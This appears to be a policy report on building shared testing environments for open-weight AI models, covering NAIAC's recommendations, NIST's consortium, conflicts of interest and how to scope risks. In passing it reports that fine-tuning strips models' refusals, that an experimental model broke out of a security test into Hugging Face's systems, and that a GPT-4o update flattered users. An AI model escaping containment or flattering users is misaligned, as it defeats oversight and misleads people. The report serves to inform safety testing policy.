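# Shared testing environments for openly available generative AI models

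## Why openly available models are hard to test

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images or code in answer to a request. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Others publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. A shared testing environment is used to find out what risks these published models carry. Government, companies, universities and civil society groups jointly supply the computers, software, test questions, staff and rules, and use them to examine models under known conditions. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of experts that advises the US president, recommended in October 2023 that these groups build such environments together.

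### Weights, variants and safeguards

A developer publishes mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, describe them as the parameters that a model learns in training and that make it work. Training is the long process of adjusting these numbers until the output is good enough. After that the numbers stay fixed, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

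An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Journalists and officials often call such models "open source", but strictly, an open-source model also comes with its code and enough documentation of its training data for others to study how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the training data documentation that the standard definition requires. Testers therefore usually have a model's weights but little record of the data used to train it.

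People who download a model usually modify it. Many fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than the original training, which is why so many people can do it.

Others quantize the model, storing each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on less hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the saving for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 processors. At 8 bits, it fills 405 gigabytes and needs eight. At early 2025 prices, this cut the minimum cost of processors from about $300,000 to about $200,000. Quantizing rounds the weights, however,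 so the model can perform worse than the original. A variant is any altered copy of a released model, whether compressed, trained further or merged with another model.

Developers protect models against misuse with model-level and system-level safeguards. Training builds model-level safeguards into the weights by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a weapon. System-level safeguards are separate software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A company that runs its own model can use both, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this step trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

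A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but more training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training has consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustment to the weights. Methods designed to resist such tampering have lasted several hundred steps at best when outside testers attacked them. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

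### What the committee recommended

In July 2023 several American technology companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test their models and share information on risks. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so they excluded older commercial systems and the open models of the day, such as Meta's Llama 2. NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) responded to that gap. The committee thought the risks of these systems were largely a "known unknown" to everyone outside a few companies.

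They divided the problem by who controls access. Where a company controls access to its model, they asked the administration to encourage the company to extend its voluntary commitments to less advanced systems, according to the risk each one posed. The company would have these systems tested independently, work to identify risks and share what it found.

Some models have "unconstrained access", meaning chiefly open-source models that people can use and alter without the developer's control. For these, the committee wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods, to work with academia, civil society, advocacy organizations and industry "where legally and technically feasible". Together they would develop test environments, measurement systems, testing tools and methods for determining the critical risks.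 The test environments would include sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems where a program can't do outside damage. The committee gave examples of risks but deliberately set no scope for the analyses, so that the scope could stay flexible and come partly from public consultation. It named no budget or deadline.

Disclosure helps more with models that a company controls than with openly available ones. The company may already have attacked its model in-house to find weaknesses, or hired auditors to look for bias. Outsiders cannot see the results, so a promise to share them helps a great deal. When thousands of strangers have altered a model, there may be no results to share. In that case, someone has to build the means of testing it.

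The committee's title places these models away from the frontier, which was a fair description of most open models in 2023 but doesn't fit the leading ones of late 2026. On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about three months behind the best closed models. The strongest American one was Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier. Which of the two is stronger depends on the test. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo beat Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on a private set of software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, but lost by 74.2 to 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. When testers miss something in a leading open model, they are now missing it in a system close to the best AI available.

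### No fixed target

The first of the two difficulties the committee described is that an open model has no single version to test. A test result applies only to the weights and software that were tested. Suppose testers ask a newly released model for a computer virus a hundred times, and it refuses every time. A week later, someone fine-tunes the model to stop refusing and posts the new version. The testers' score is still correct for the original model, but an attacker would use the modified one.

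A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts may weaken a safeguard without noticing. Casper and colleagues cite research in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behavior in models that were fairly safe as released. People also commonly remove safeguards on purpose, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them.

There are now far more variants than anyone could test by hand. At the start of December 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than three million public models, and developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). NAIAC had asked for an environment and a methodology that would scale to many variants of one base model, but conceded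 that it knew of no path to either. Casper and colleagues still list evaluating thousands of models among the field's open problems.

The software around the weights also varies, so two people running identical weights can face quite different risks. A model that can access files and run code becomes an agent that can do much more than answer questions. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safety increasingly depends on this whole system, including the permissions an agent receives.

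A downloaded model file never changes, so a test of it is easier to repeat than a test of a model on a company's servers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Miller and colleagues point out that when a developer retires an old version, nobody can replicate the findings based on it. But testers can't assume that a result for one open-weight file also holds for the models derived from it. A company that changes a hosted model can test the change beforehand, whereas nobody keeps a full list of the changes made to an open one.

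### What a release makes impossible

Every request to a hosted model passes through its operator's servers. The operator can look for signs of misuse, close accounts, and replace the model for all users at once. Once the weights are published, the developer loses these controls over any copies people have downloaded. It can stop distributing the file, which makes it harder to find, and it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

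OpenAI experienced both situations within four months in 2025. On April 24 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and that by Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required nothing from users.

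In August, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that their risks differ from those of its proprietary models. After release, determined attackers could fine-tune the open models to bypass refusals or to do harm directly, and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access. Businesses that wanted the system-level safeguards of OpenAI's own products would in some cases have to rebuild them. Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast with GPT-4o, put downloads of the larger model at over three million a month.

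The GPT-4o episode shows that testing before release can miss a fault. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It discovered the fault once the update was in use and could still correct it. If the same fault had been in a set of published weights, it would have been discovered just as late, and people who had downloaded the weights could have chosen not to adopt the correction.

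OpenAI tried to address this problem before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the larger model as an attacker might, for dangerous work in biology, chemistry and hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

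Some developers offer a model only on their own servers before releasing its weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot put the model on its own servers on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4. The company met that deadline. During those twelve days, it could have withdrawn or altered the model for everyone who used it.

### What a release makes possible, and who can use it

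The same loss of control lets outsiders test without asking permission. Miller and colleagues read 258 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, that needed access to a model's weights, and sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use. Five are impossible without the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its inner workings, are possible on some closed models in a very limited form. The eighth is prompting, which means sending a model requests and studying the answers. In 137 papers on closed models, researchers used almost no method except prompting. An outsider who wants to know how easily a safeguard can be removed, or what happens inside a model when it refuses a request, needs the other methods.

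Restrictions on commercial models can hinder security research. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analyzing some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defense, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it.

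The second difficulty NAIAC identified was that the people who knew most about attacking generative models in order to test them worked in private companies, where they could face significant legal and technical obstacles to working with open-source systems. The committee did not say what these obstacles were. Universities, civil society and government could work with the models more easily but typically lacked some of the experience needed to design an informative test. NAIAC called the two difficulties interlocking. The endless supply of variants calls for many testers, but the experienced ones worked where testing open-source models was hardest.

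The division was probably never that strict. Nearly 90% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample had authors at academic institutions, about half had authors at companies, and around 35% had both. Corporate lawyers evidently did not keep company researchers away from open models entirely. But the sample covers research of every kind, so it is weak evidence about who can run a good test for dangerous capabilities.

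Hardware is another obstacle, and a bigger one than before. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-class model. Storing three trillion weights at 8 bits each takes about 3,000 gigabytes, the memory of some 38 H100 processors, and handling requests takes more. Few university departments own that much hardware. Testers can rent it. They can also use smaller models, as most of the researchers in Miller and colleagues' sample did, but the models that most need testing are among the largest.

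Governments also have their own testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government and has evaluated several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, and NIST lists a joint exercise between the two. CAISI's position has become less certain. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so universities and civil society groups can learn less from the government's most experienced testers.

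## Choosing the host, the members and the agreement

NAIAC did not say who should run the test environments it recommended, who should pay for them or who should have the final say over a result. These choices come before any testing. The host of a partnership usually controls the computers and employs the staff, so it has a lot of influence over which models the partnership tests and what the public learns.

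### Four possible hosts

A government agency can convene a broad consortium, as NIST has done with its AI Consortium. A government institute can test alone or under agreements with individual organizations, as CAISI does. Companies can form an alliance, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and several others launched in July 2026. A neutral foundation, meaning one that doesn't sell AI models, can run a project in the open. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, does this with Eclipse PanEval.

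| Host | Who pays | Who decides | Who stays outside | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-convened consortium | The agency; members add staff time, data, equipment and a small fee | The agency | Individuals, and groups that can't spare staff or accept the agreement | NIST AI Consortium |
| Government institute, alone or under bilateral agreements | Taxpayers | The institute and the officials above it | Everyone without an agreement | CAISI |
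| Industry alliance | Normally the member companies | Normally the member companies | Some rivals, and usually civil society | Open Secure AI Alliance, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| Neutral foundation | Normally the foundation's members, and employers whose staff contribute | Contributors, under the foundation's rules | Groups with no engineers to spare, and testers whose material must stay secret | Eclipse PanEval |

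An industry alliance can start quickly because its members already have engineers and hardware. The Open Secure AI Alliance is a cross-industry group that aims to promote safety and security (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026) and to improve cyber defenses through open, secure AI (Saran, *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness*, 2026). In *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, Cawley (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members and asks whether the alliance was a response to the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

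Nvidia sells processors that people use to run open models, so it gains when more people run them. An alliance with that interest has good reason to find and fix security holes, since insecure models would put customers off, but much less reason to announce that a member's model was too dangerous to publish.

PanEval is an open-source platform for benchmarking AI models on accuracy, safety, bias and robustness. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*, companies, academics and independent developers can contribute on equal terms, and no single organization controls the project's direction. PanEval grew out of FlagEval, a framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but has its own code, so European users don't depend on decisions in Beijing.

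The foundation's announcement does not name a funder, although running benchmarks on very large models is expensive. Organizations that can pay engineers to take part also benefit most from equal footing. An open project is poorly suited to holding test questions about weapons, which it would have to keep in a closed section.

### The NIST consortium

NIST opened its consortium, then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, to applicants on November 2, 2023, within weeks of NAIAC's recommendation. Accepted applicants would sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the US contract under which outside bodies do joint research with a federal agency (NIST, 2023). NIST had received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium began with about 200 partners and grew to about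 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. They included state and local governments, nonprofits and large technology companies. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the companies.

On paper, this was close to the mix NAIAC had asked for. NIST also promised that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop reports that the agency shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it was unclear what the group had done since it was set up.

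On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and called for new members. The consortium would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. The change carried out a recommendation in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, under which the consortium would develop measurement methods that promote AI development.

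Six task groups do the work. One writes early versions of testing and evaluation standards, called "zero drafts", which NIST will pass to private standards bodies. Another writes templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests. A group on evaluation methods identifies gaps and open questions in the science, and a group on annotation builds tools for ARIA, a NIST program that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.

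The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on weaknesses of language models such as leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, whose members share ways of measuring what AI can do in those fields.

None of the six focuses on openly available models or is responsible for building an environment where members test models together, but their documents could still help anyone who built one. For example, a standard template that recorded the exact model variant, its numerical precision and the surrounding software would let one laboratory check another's result.

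At the end of July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. The most recent public document about the consortium is its invitation to join, which NIST updated on October 20. The invitation now describes the consortium's purpose as promoting the development of "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, but it mentions no meetings, results or new members. Only members receive the complete list of activities, with its goals and outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether work restarted on time. The members may well be meeting, since the old consortium also left no public record, but the public and the many developers outside the consortium don't benefit from work they can't see.

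### What members sign

The 2023 CRADA template sets an annual fee of $1,000. If 280 organizations paid it, the consortium would receive $280,000 a year. The 38 H100 processors needed to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory would cost about $950,000 at the early 2025 price of about $25,000 each, so a year's fees would buy fewer than a third of them. Many small groups could afford the fee, but a test environment on these terms would have to rely on the agency's budget and on hardware lent by members.

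The template gives NIST final authority. Members can argue for testing a certain model or risk, but they can't outvote the agency. This avoids deadlock among hundreds of organizations with competing interests, but it also means the consortium can be no more independent than NIST.

Results go into the public domain, so anyone may use them without permission or payment. This suits open models well because a two-person company that adapts a model can use the same results as Google. However, the template provides for a 30-day review before publication.

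A month's delay in publishing findings can matter a great deal for an open model, though it hardly matters for research on measurement. Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers for only 12 days before publishing the weights. If testers had found a serious fault on the first day and waited 30 days to publish it, their warning would have appeared 18 days after people could first download the model.

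The template also limits what members may say in public and excludes national-security results on specific models. The exclusion is reasonable because a detailed report that a certain model helps with a certain weapon would be useful to someone trying to build that weapon. But this is also the information that people deciding whether to host or distribute a model most need. Under these terms, the public could not count on the consortium for even a warning without details.

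In 2026 NIST sent every original member with an active agreement an amendment to sign. What is publicly known about its contents comes mainly from NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated on July 30. The amendment restricts members' public statements about the consortium to a single approved text, which describes the group's purpose and includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members may also repost NIST's announcements. They must send NIST drafts of opinion articles and other outside pieces for review and clearance. The agency warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved text.

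A chip company loses little by agreeing to this, but public criticism is a large part of an advocacy group's work. A member that believed the consortium was neglecting open models would need NIST's clearance to publish an article saying so. Some groups will refuse these terms, and those most willing to criticize NIST are the most likely to refuse.

NIST's FAQs do not cover the fee, the public-domain rule or the 30-day review. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the May notice, describes joining as free, which is weak evidence that the fee no longer applies. According to the summary, any national security research the consortium takes up will be done in separate groups with extra security requirements, and NIST alone will decide who takes part.

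Partners building a test environment for open models could borrow much of this agreement, especially the public-domain rule, but they would need to change at least two of its terms. The review period should shrink to a few days when a release is close, and members should be free to publish disagreement as long as they reveal no protected material. If the host withholds a result for security reasons, it could still publish that the result exists, with the name of the model and the date of the test.

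### Who tests particular models

These documents suggest that institutes, rather than broad partnerships, assess particular products. This is mostly true of the US government. The approved text rules out evaluating commercial products inside the consortium, and CAISI evaluates them through much narrower channels.

NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in a March presentation that, for its most sensitive work, CAISI has memoranda of understanding with leading AI companies, UK AISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The memoranda provide for privileged access to models before and after release and for confidential sharing of results. They also waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers to attack a model's safeguards.

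CAISI has separate agreements, including CRADAs, with METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that test for dangerous capabilities, and with the research organization RAND, the company Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University and others. It also has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Through the CRADAs and similar contracts, CAISI gets private benchmarks and proprietary data, and can share benchmarks that it has improved. NIST also counts the more than 290 organizations in the consortium among these partners. The presentation does not say that these partners get the access to models and results that the memoranda provide.

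The government also has a partnership for testing specific models, but only among its own agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024. CAISI chairs it. The founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

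Each member of TRAINS contributes expertise and equipment that the others lack. The Department of Energy, for example, brought ten of its national laboratories. Members develop tests and assess risks together, and they carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. TRAINS is closer than the consortium to the pooled environment that NAIAC wanted, but it has no members from universities, companies or civil society, and it passes its findings to the national security agencies.

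PanEval doesn't fit the division, because it both invites wide participation and exists to evaluate particular models. But its announcement describes a platform for benchmarks and doesn't mention the closed testing that dangerous capabilities require. The phrase "commercial products" also leaves some doubt about which models members of the NIST consortium can test. A model that a university publishes free of charge is arguably not a commercial product, so members might be able to test it. But the best-known open-weight models come from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and the approved text doesn't exempt products whose weights are free to download.

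The division makes more sense for closed models than for open ones. To examine a closed model thoroughly, CAISI needs the company's cooperation, and the company will want confidentiality and a small number of testers in return. Testers of a published model need no such agreement, though they must follow its license. Confidential agreements are still useful for testing before release, and dangerous findings need protection in either case. But for most tests of a published model, no company can insist that the group stay small. A broad partnership could therefore test open models under fewer restrictions than CAISI accepts for closed ones, if its host allowed it.

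### Money and conflicts of interest

Testers often depend on the companies whose models they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies choose. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says many assessors are small organizations, and so are vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on AI companies. An assessor with two or three large clients risks losing its next contract when it reports a bad result.

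When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises on technology policy, gathered public comments on AI accountability, some respondents worried that auditors could be captured by those who hire them. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) also records complaints about shortages of qualified evaluators, money, data and computing power. NTIA favored more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming.

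In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, help new ones enter the market and assign an auditor to each audit. This would prevent developers from picking lenient auditors. The Federation compares this arrangement with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

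The proposal would work less well for open models. An American company that sells a model has customers and a reputation to protect, so it may see a reason to opt in. A foreign developer may not see one, and somebody who fine-tunes a model and posts it for free has no revenue to pay for an audit. Charging developers for each audit would therefore leave most variants with nobody to pay for testing them. A shared environment could instead charge the larger companies a fee, whether or not it was testing their models, and let the partnership decide where to spend the money. Companies that profit from hosting open models could contribute too.

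Small groups need simple paperwork as well as a low fee, as membership in the NIST consortium shows. NIST estimates that the letter of interest takes about five minutes. After that, an organization must have someone with legal authority sign the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and must name every individual who will take part, including people who help informally or for a short time. Adding a person requires an amendment, and that person may not participate until NIST has returned the signed document. A large company has a legal department to handle this, but a civil society group that relies on volunteers and short contracts could spend a good part of its time on it.

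Members also need something to contribute, such as technical expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or meeting space. The accepted fields of expertise include governance, workforce skills and economic analysis, so an organization without engineers can qualify, but it still has to pay the people it sends. A partnership that wants civil society groups to take part regularly should pay for their time from the common budget, because direct payment from a member company would create the same dependence that is a problem for small assessors.

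Individuals can't join the consortium, although foreign organizations can. This is a loss for testing open models, because some of the people who know most about removing safeguards or merging models work alone and publish on sites such as Hugging Face under their own names or pseudonyms. A university or nonprofit could sponsor them as named participants, which would give the host access to their skills and someone to hold accountable.

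Disclosure would help outsiders judge whatever conflicts remain. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports omitted crucial context, including the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposes a short standard record, called an audit card, that states who the auditors were, what they examined, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A shared environment could require an audit card with every result. For joint tests, the card would need to identify which member paid for the work and which supplied the model.

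### Depending on a government

A government host brings public money, legal authority and access to classified knowledge, but its priorities can change with an election or a presidential order. The 2023 consortium aimed to develop a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". Its successor promotes the development and use of AI, and NIST states that its activities may change with the priorities of the US government. Existing members had to sign the amendment accepting the new direction.

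The AI Action Plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's general guide for organizations that use AI. The old consortium was supposed to put that framework into practice. The BENGAL group still works on misinformation, but a civil society group that joined the old consortium in 2024 to study discrimination by AI systems had reason to wonder in 2026 whether its subject still had a place.

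CAISI's recent history shows how vulnerable a testing institute can be. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

Some critics fear that closer White House supervision could lead officials to alter or soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others told ABC News that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and more money would not make up for unreliable findings.

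CAISI still publishes some of its work. Under its new name, it is seeking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do, as NIST announced. Guidance on how to test is useful to everyone, but it doesn't include results for particular models. Similarly, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without seeing the framework, universities and nonprofits can't build tests compatible with it.

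Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* proposes moving some testing out of the executive branch. Congress would set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test the models that the government uses, and the team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. It would check in particular that no model was secretly loyal to officials in the executive branch, which an evaluator answering to those officials would be badly placed to do. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should have private auditors do the evaluations and limit the government to overseeing them.

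Control of Congress also changes, and private auditors have clients, so no host can remove the risk completely. The partners can limit the damage by making sure the work can continue if the host withdraws. PanEval is a small example, because its code is separate and its developers can maintain it whatever happens to FlagEval. A shared test environment could keep its software under an open license, store protected test questions with at least two members, and secure funding for several years at a time. Another member could then take over without starting again if a new government lost interest.

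### A small expert body or a broad partnership

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose a small expert body for the European Union in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but no common standards existed for doing this well. The body, a vetted group of independent researchers, would write such standards and revise them regularly, for instance every twelve months. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations by developers, regulators and third parties.

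Members would come from universities, civil society, auditing organizations and government. The paper considers two possible hosts within the EU's institutions. In one, members would have to be independent of industry, though industry experts could still advise from outside, while in the other, industry experts could be members.

A small body has clear advantages when a new model appears every few weeks. It can decide without consulting 280 organizations, check the background of everyone who handles dangerous material, and choose its members for their skill. NIST instead admits organizations with complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, a rule that is simple and hard to manipulate but poorly suited to finding the best testers.

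Paskov and colleagues describe how their taskforce could fail. It might not match industry salaries, and strict rules against ties to industry would shrink the pool of candidates further. This is a serious problem if NAIAC was right that much of the experience sat inside companies. If the taskforce's procedures were slow, its standards could fall behind the technology. The standards could also burden evaluators so heavily that fewer people entered the field, or give the public false confidence that the risks were under control. A small group is also easier to capture, since a company or ministry needs to win over only a few people.

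A broad partnership helps most in deciding what to look for. OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which ordinary users encountered within days. Experts with similar training tend to share blind spots. Teachers, doctors, local officials and people who work with victims of fraud will think of harms that a security researcher does not. A broad partnership can also divide the testing of thousands of variants among many laboratories, which is more work than a small taskforce could do alone.

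The NIST consortium shows that having many members does little to spread power. Its members can't outvote the host, publish freely about the group or count on seeing results about national security. A taskforce of fifteen people with a legal right to publish might serve the public better than a consortium of 280 members who lack that right.

The two forms can work together. A broad assembly could choose the risks, approve the budget and set the rules for publication, while a small vetted team runs the tests that involve dangerous material and reports back in as much detail as security allows. Paskov and colleagues list investment in shared testing infrastructure among the approaches that could complement or replace their taskforce. NIST's plan for separate national-security groups within the consortium follows part of this design, but NIST alone would choose the participants. If the assembly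 appointed at least some of the vetted team, those members could confirm to it that a result was being kept secret for a good reason.

### How capture would show

Capture occurs when one party steers a shared body toward its own interests. A company that supplies most of the hardware may make none available when testers want to examine its model, and an agency may repeatedly send results that embarrass the government back for review. Open orders to change a result are rare. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes CAISI both the industry's main contact in government and its tester. Because companies participate voluntarily, CAISI has a reason to avoid offending them.

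CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, and its tasks under the AI Action Plan include studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Its memoranda with American companies provide for sharing results confidentially. The public therefore hears more detail about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

This pattern could be innocent, since a company that gives testers access before release can reasonably ask for confidentiality, while anyone may download DeepSeek's weights and publish what they find. But a tester that wanted to protect American companies would produce the same pattern, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless they know which models CAISI tested and what it held back.

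A shared environment could keep a public register of the models that members propose for testing. The register would show who proposed each model and when, whether the partners accepted the proposal, why they refused it if they did, and when testing ended and the result appeared. After a year, anyone could check whether results took longer to appear for members' models than for their competitors' models, or whether the partners refused proposals from civil society more often than those from companies.

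The same register should include the budget. If one company or agency supplied more than half of the money or processors, the partners and the public would then know that the project depended on it. The partners could cap any single contribution, counting donated computing at its market price. They should also record changes to a test's pass mark and explain any change made just after an important member's model has failed, even when the technical reason for it is sound.

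## Deciding which risks to test and what to compare them with

After a partnership has settled its membership and who makes decisions, it has to choose what to test. NAIAC listed three risks from widely available models. People could use the models to obtain harmful information, such as techniques for making a chemical weapon or a new computer virus. People could also obtain private information, such as a home address or a company's trade secrets. Finally, they could produce harmful content quickly, on purpose, as with disinformation, or by accident, when a model presents falsehoods as fact.

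The case for the flexible scope the committee wanted is clearer now than in 2023, when people worried that a model would tell someone how to write a virus. By 2026, models could break into simulated company networks on their own, so testing only for dangerous explanations would miss much of the danger.

Public consultation is useful because written records of harm are incomplete. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect public attention more than how often incidents happen or how severe they are. Consultation can fill some of the gaps, though critics ask who gets to define harm in the process.

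The list of risks will soon be too long to test in full, and partners who care about open models can shorten it by asking whether releasing the weights makes a risk worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses this rule. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of human control over AI, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release does.

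NAIAC's three risks would all stay on the list. For example, a company that runs an image model can label every picture as AI-generated, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the label out. A weakness of the rule is that evidence is scarcest for risks nobody has tested, so partners should not drop a risk only because the evidence is thin.

### Turning a worry into a question

The worry that open models help hackers is too vague to test until the partners specify the actor, the form of the model, the task, the comparison and the result that would matter.

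Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. Ordinary users run models unmodified, using whatever tricks others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

Testers should choose which versions of a model to test based on the actors they are studying. Ordinary users can't remove safeguards themselves, but they can download variants with the safeguards already removed, so testers studying these users should include those variants.

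The partners should decide which result would matter before they run the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to call any score acceptable. Which result matters depends partly on society's defenses. If every company that makes DNA to order checks what its customers request, a model that helps design a dangerous sequence is less useful to an attacker. Under the six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes, analysts therefore examine existing defenses as well as existing risks. They also assess how hard it would be to defend against any risk a release adds, and identify their own assumptions.

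### A cyber example

Suppose the partners ask whether a criminal with no hacking skill could take over a company network more often with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot released it, than with the best earlier open model. They might decide in advance that success in one attempt out of ten, at a price a petty criminal could afford, would be serious.

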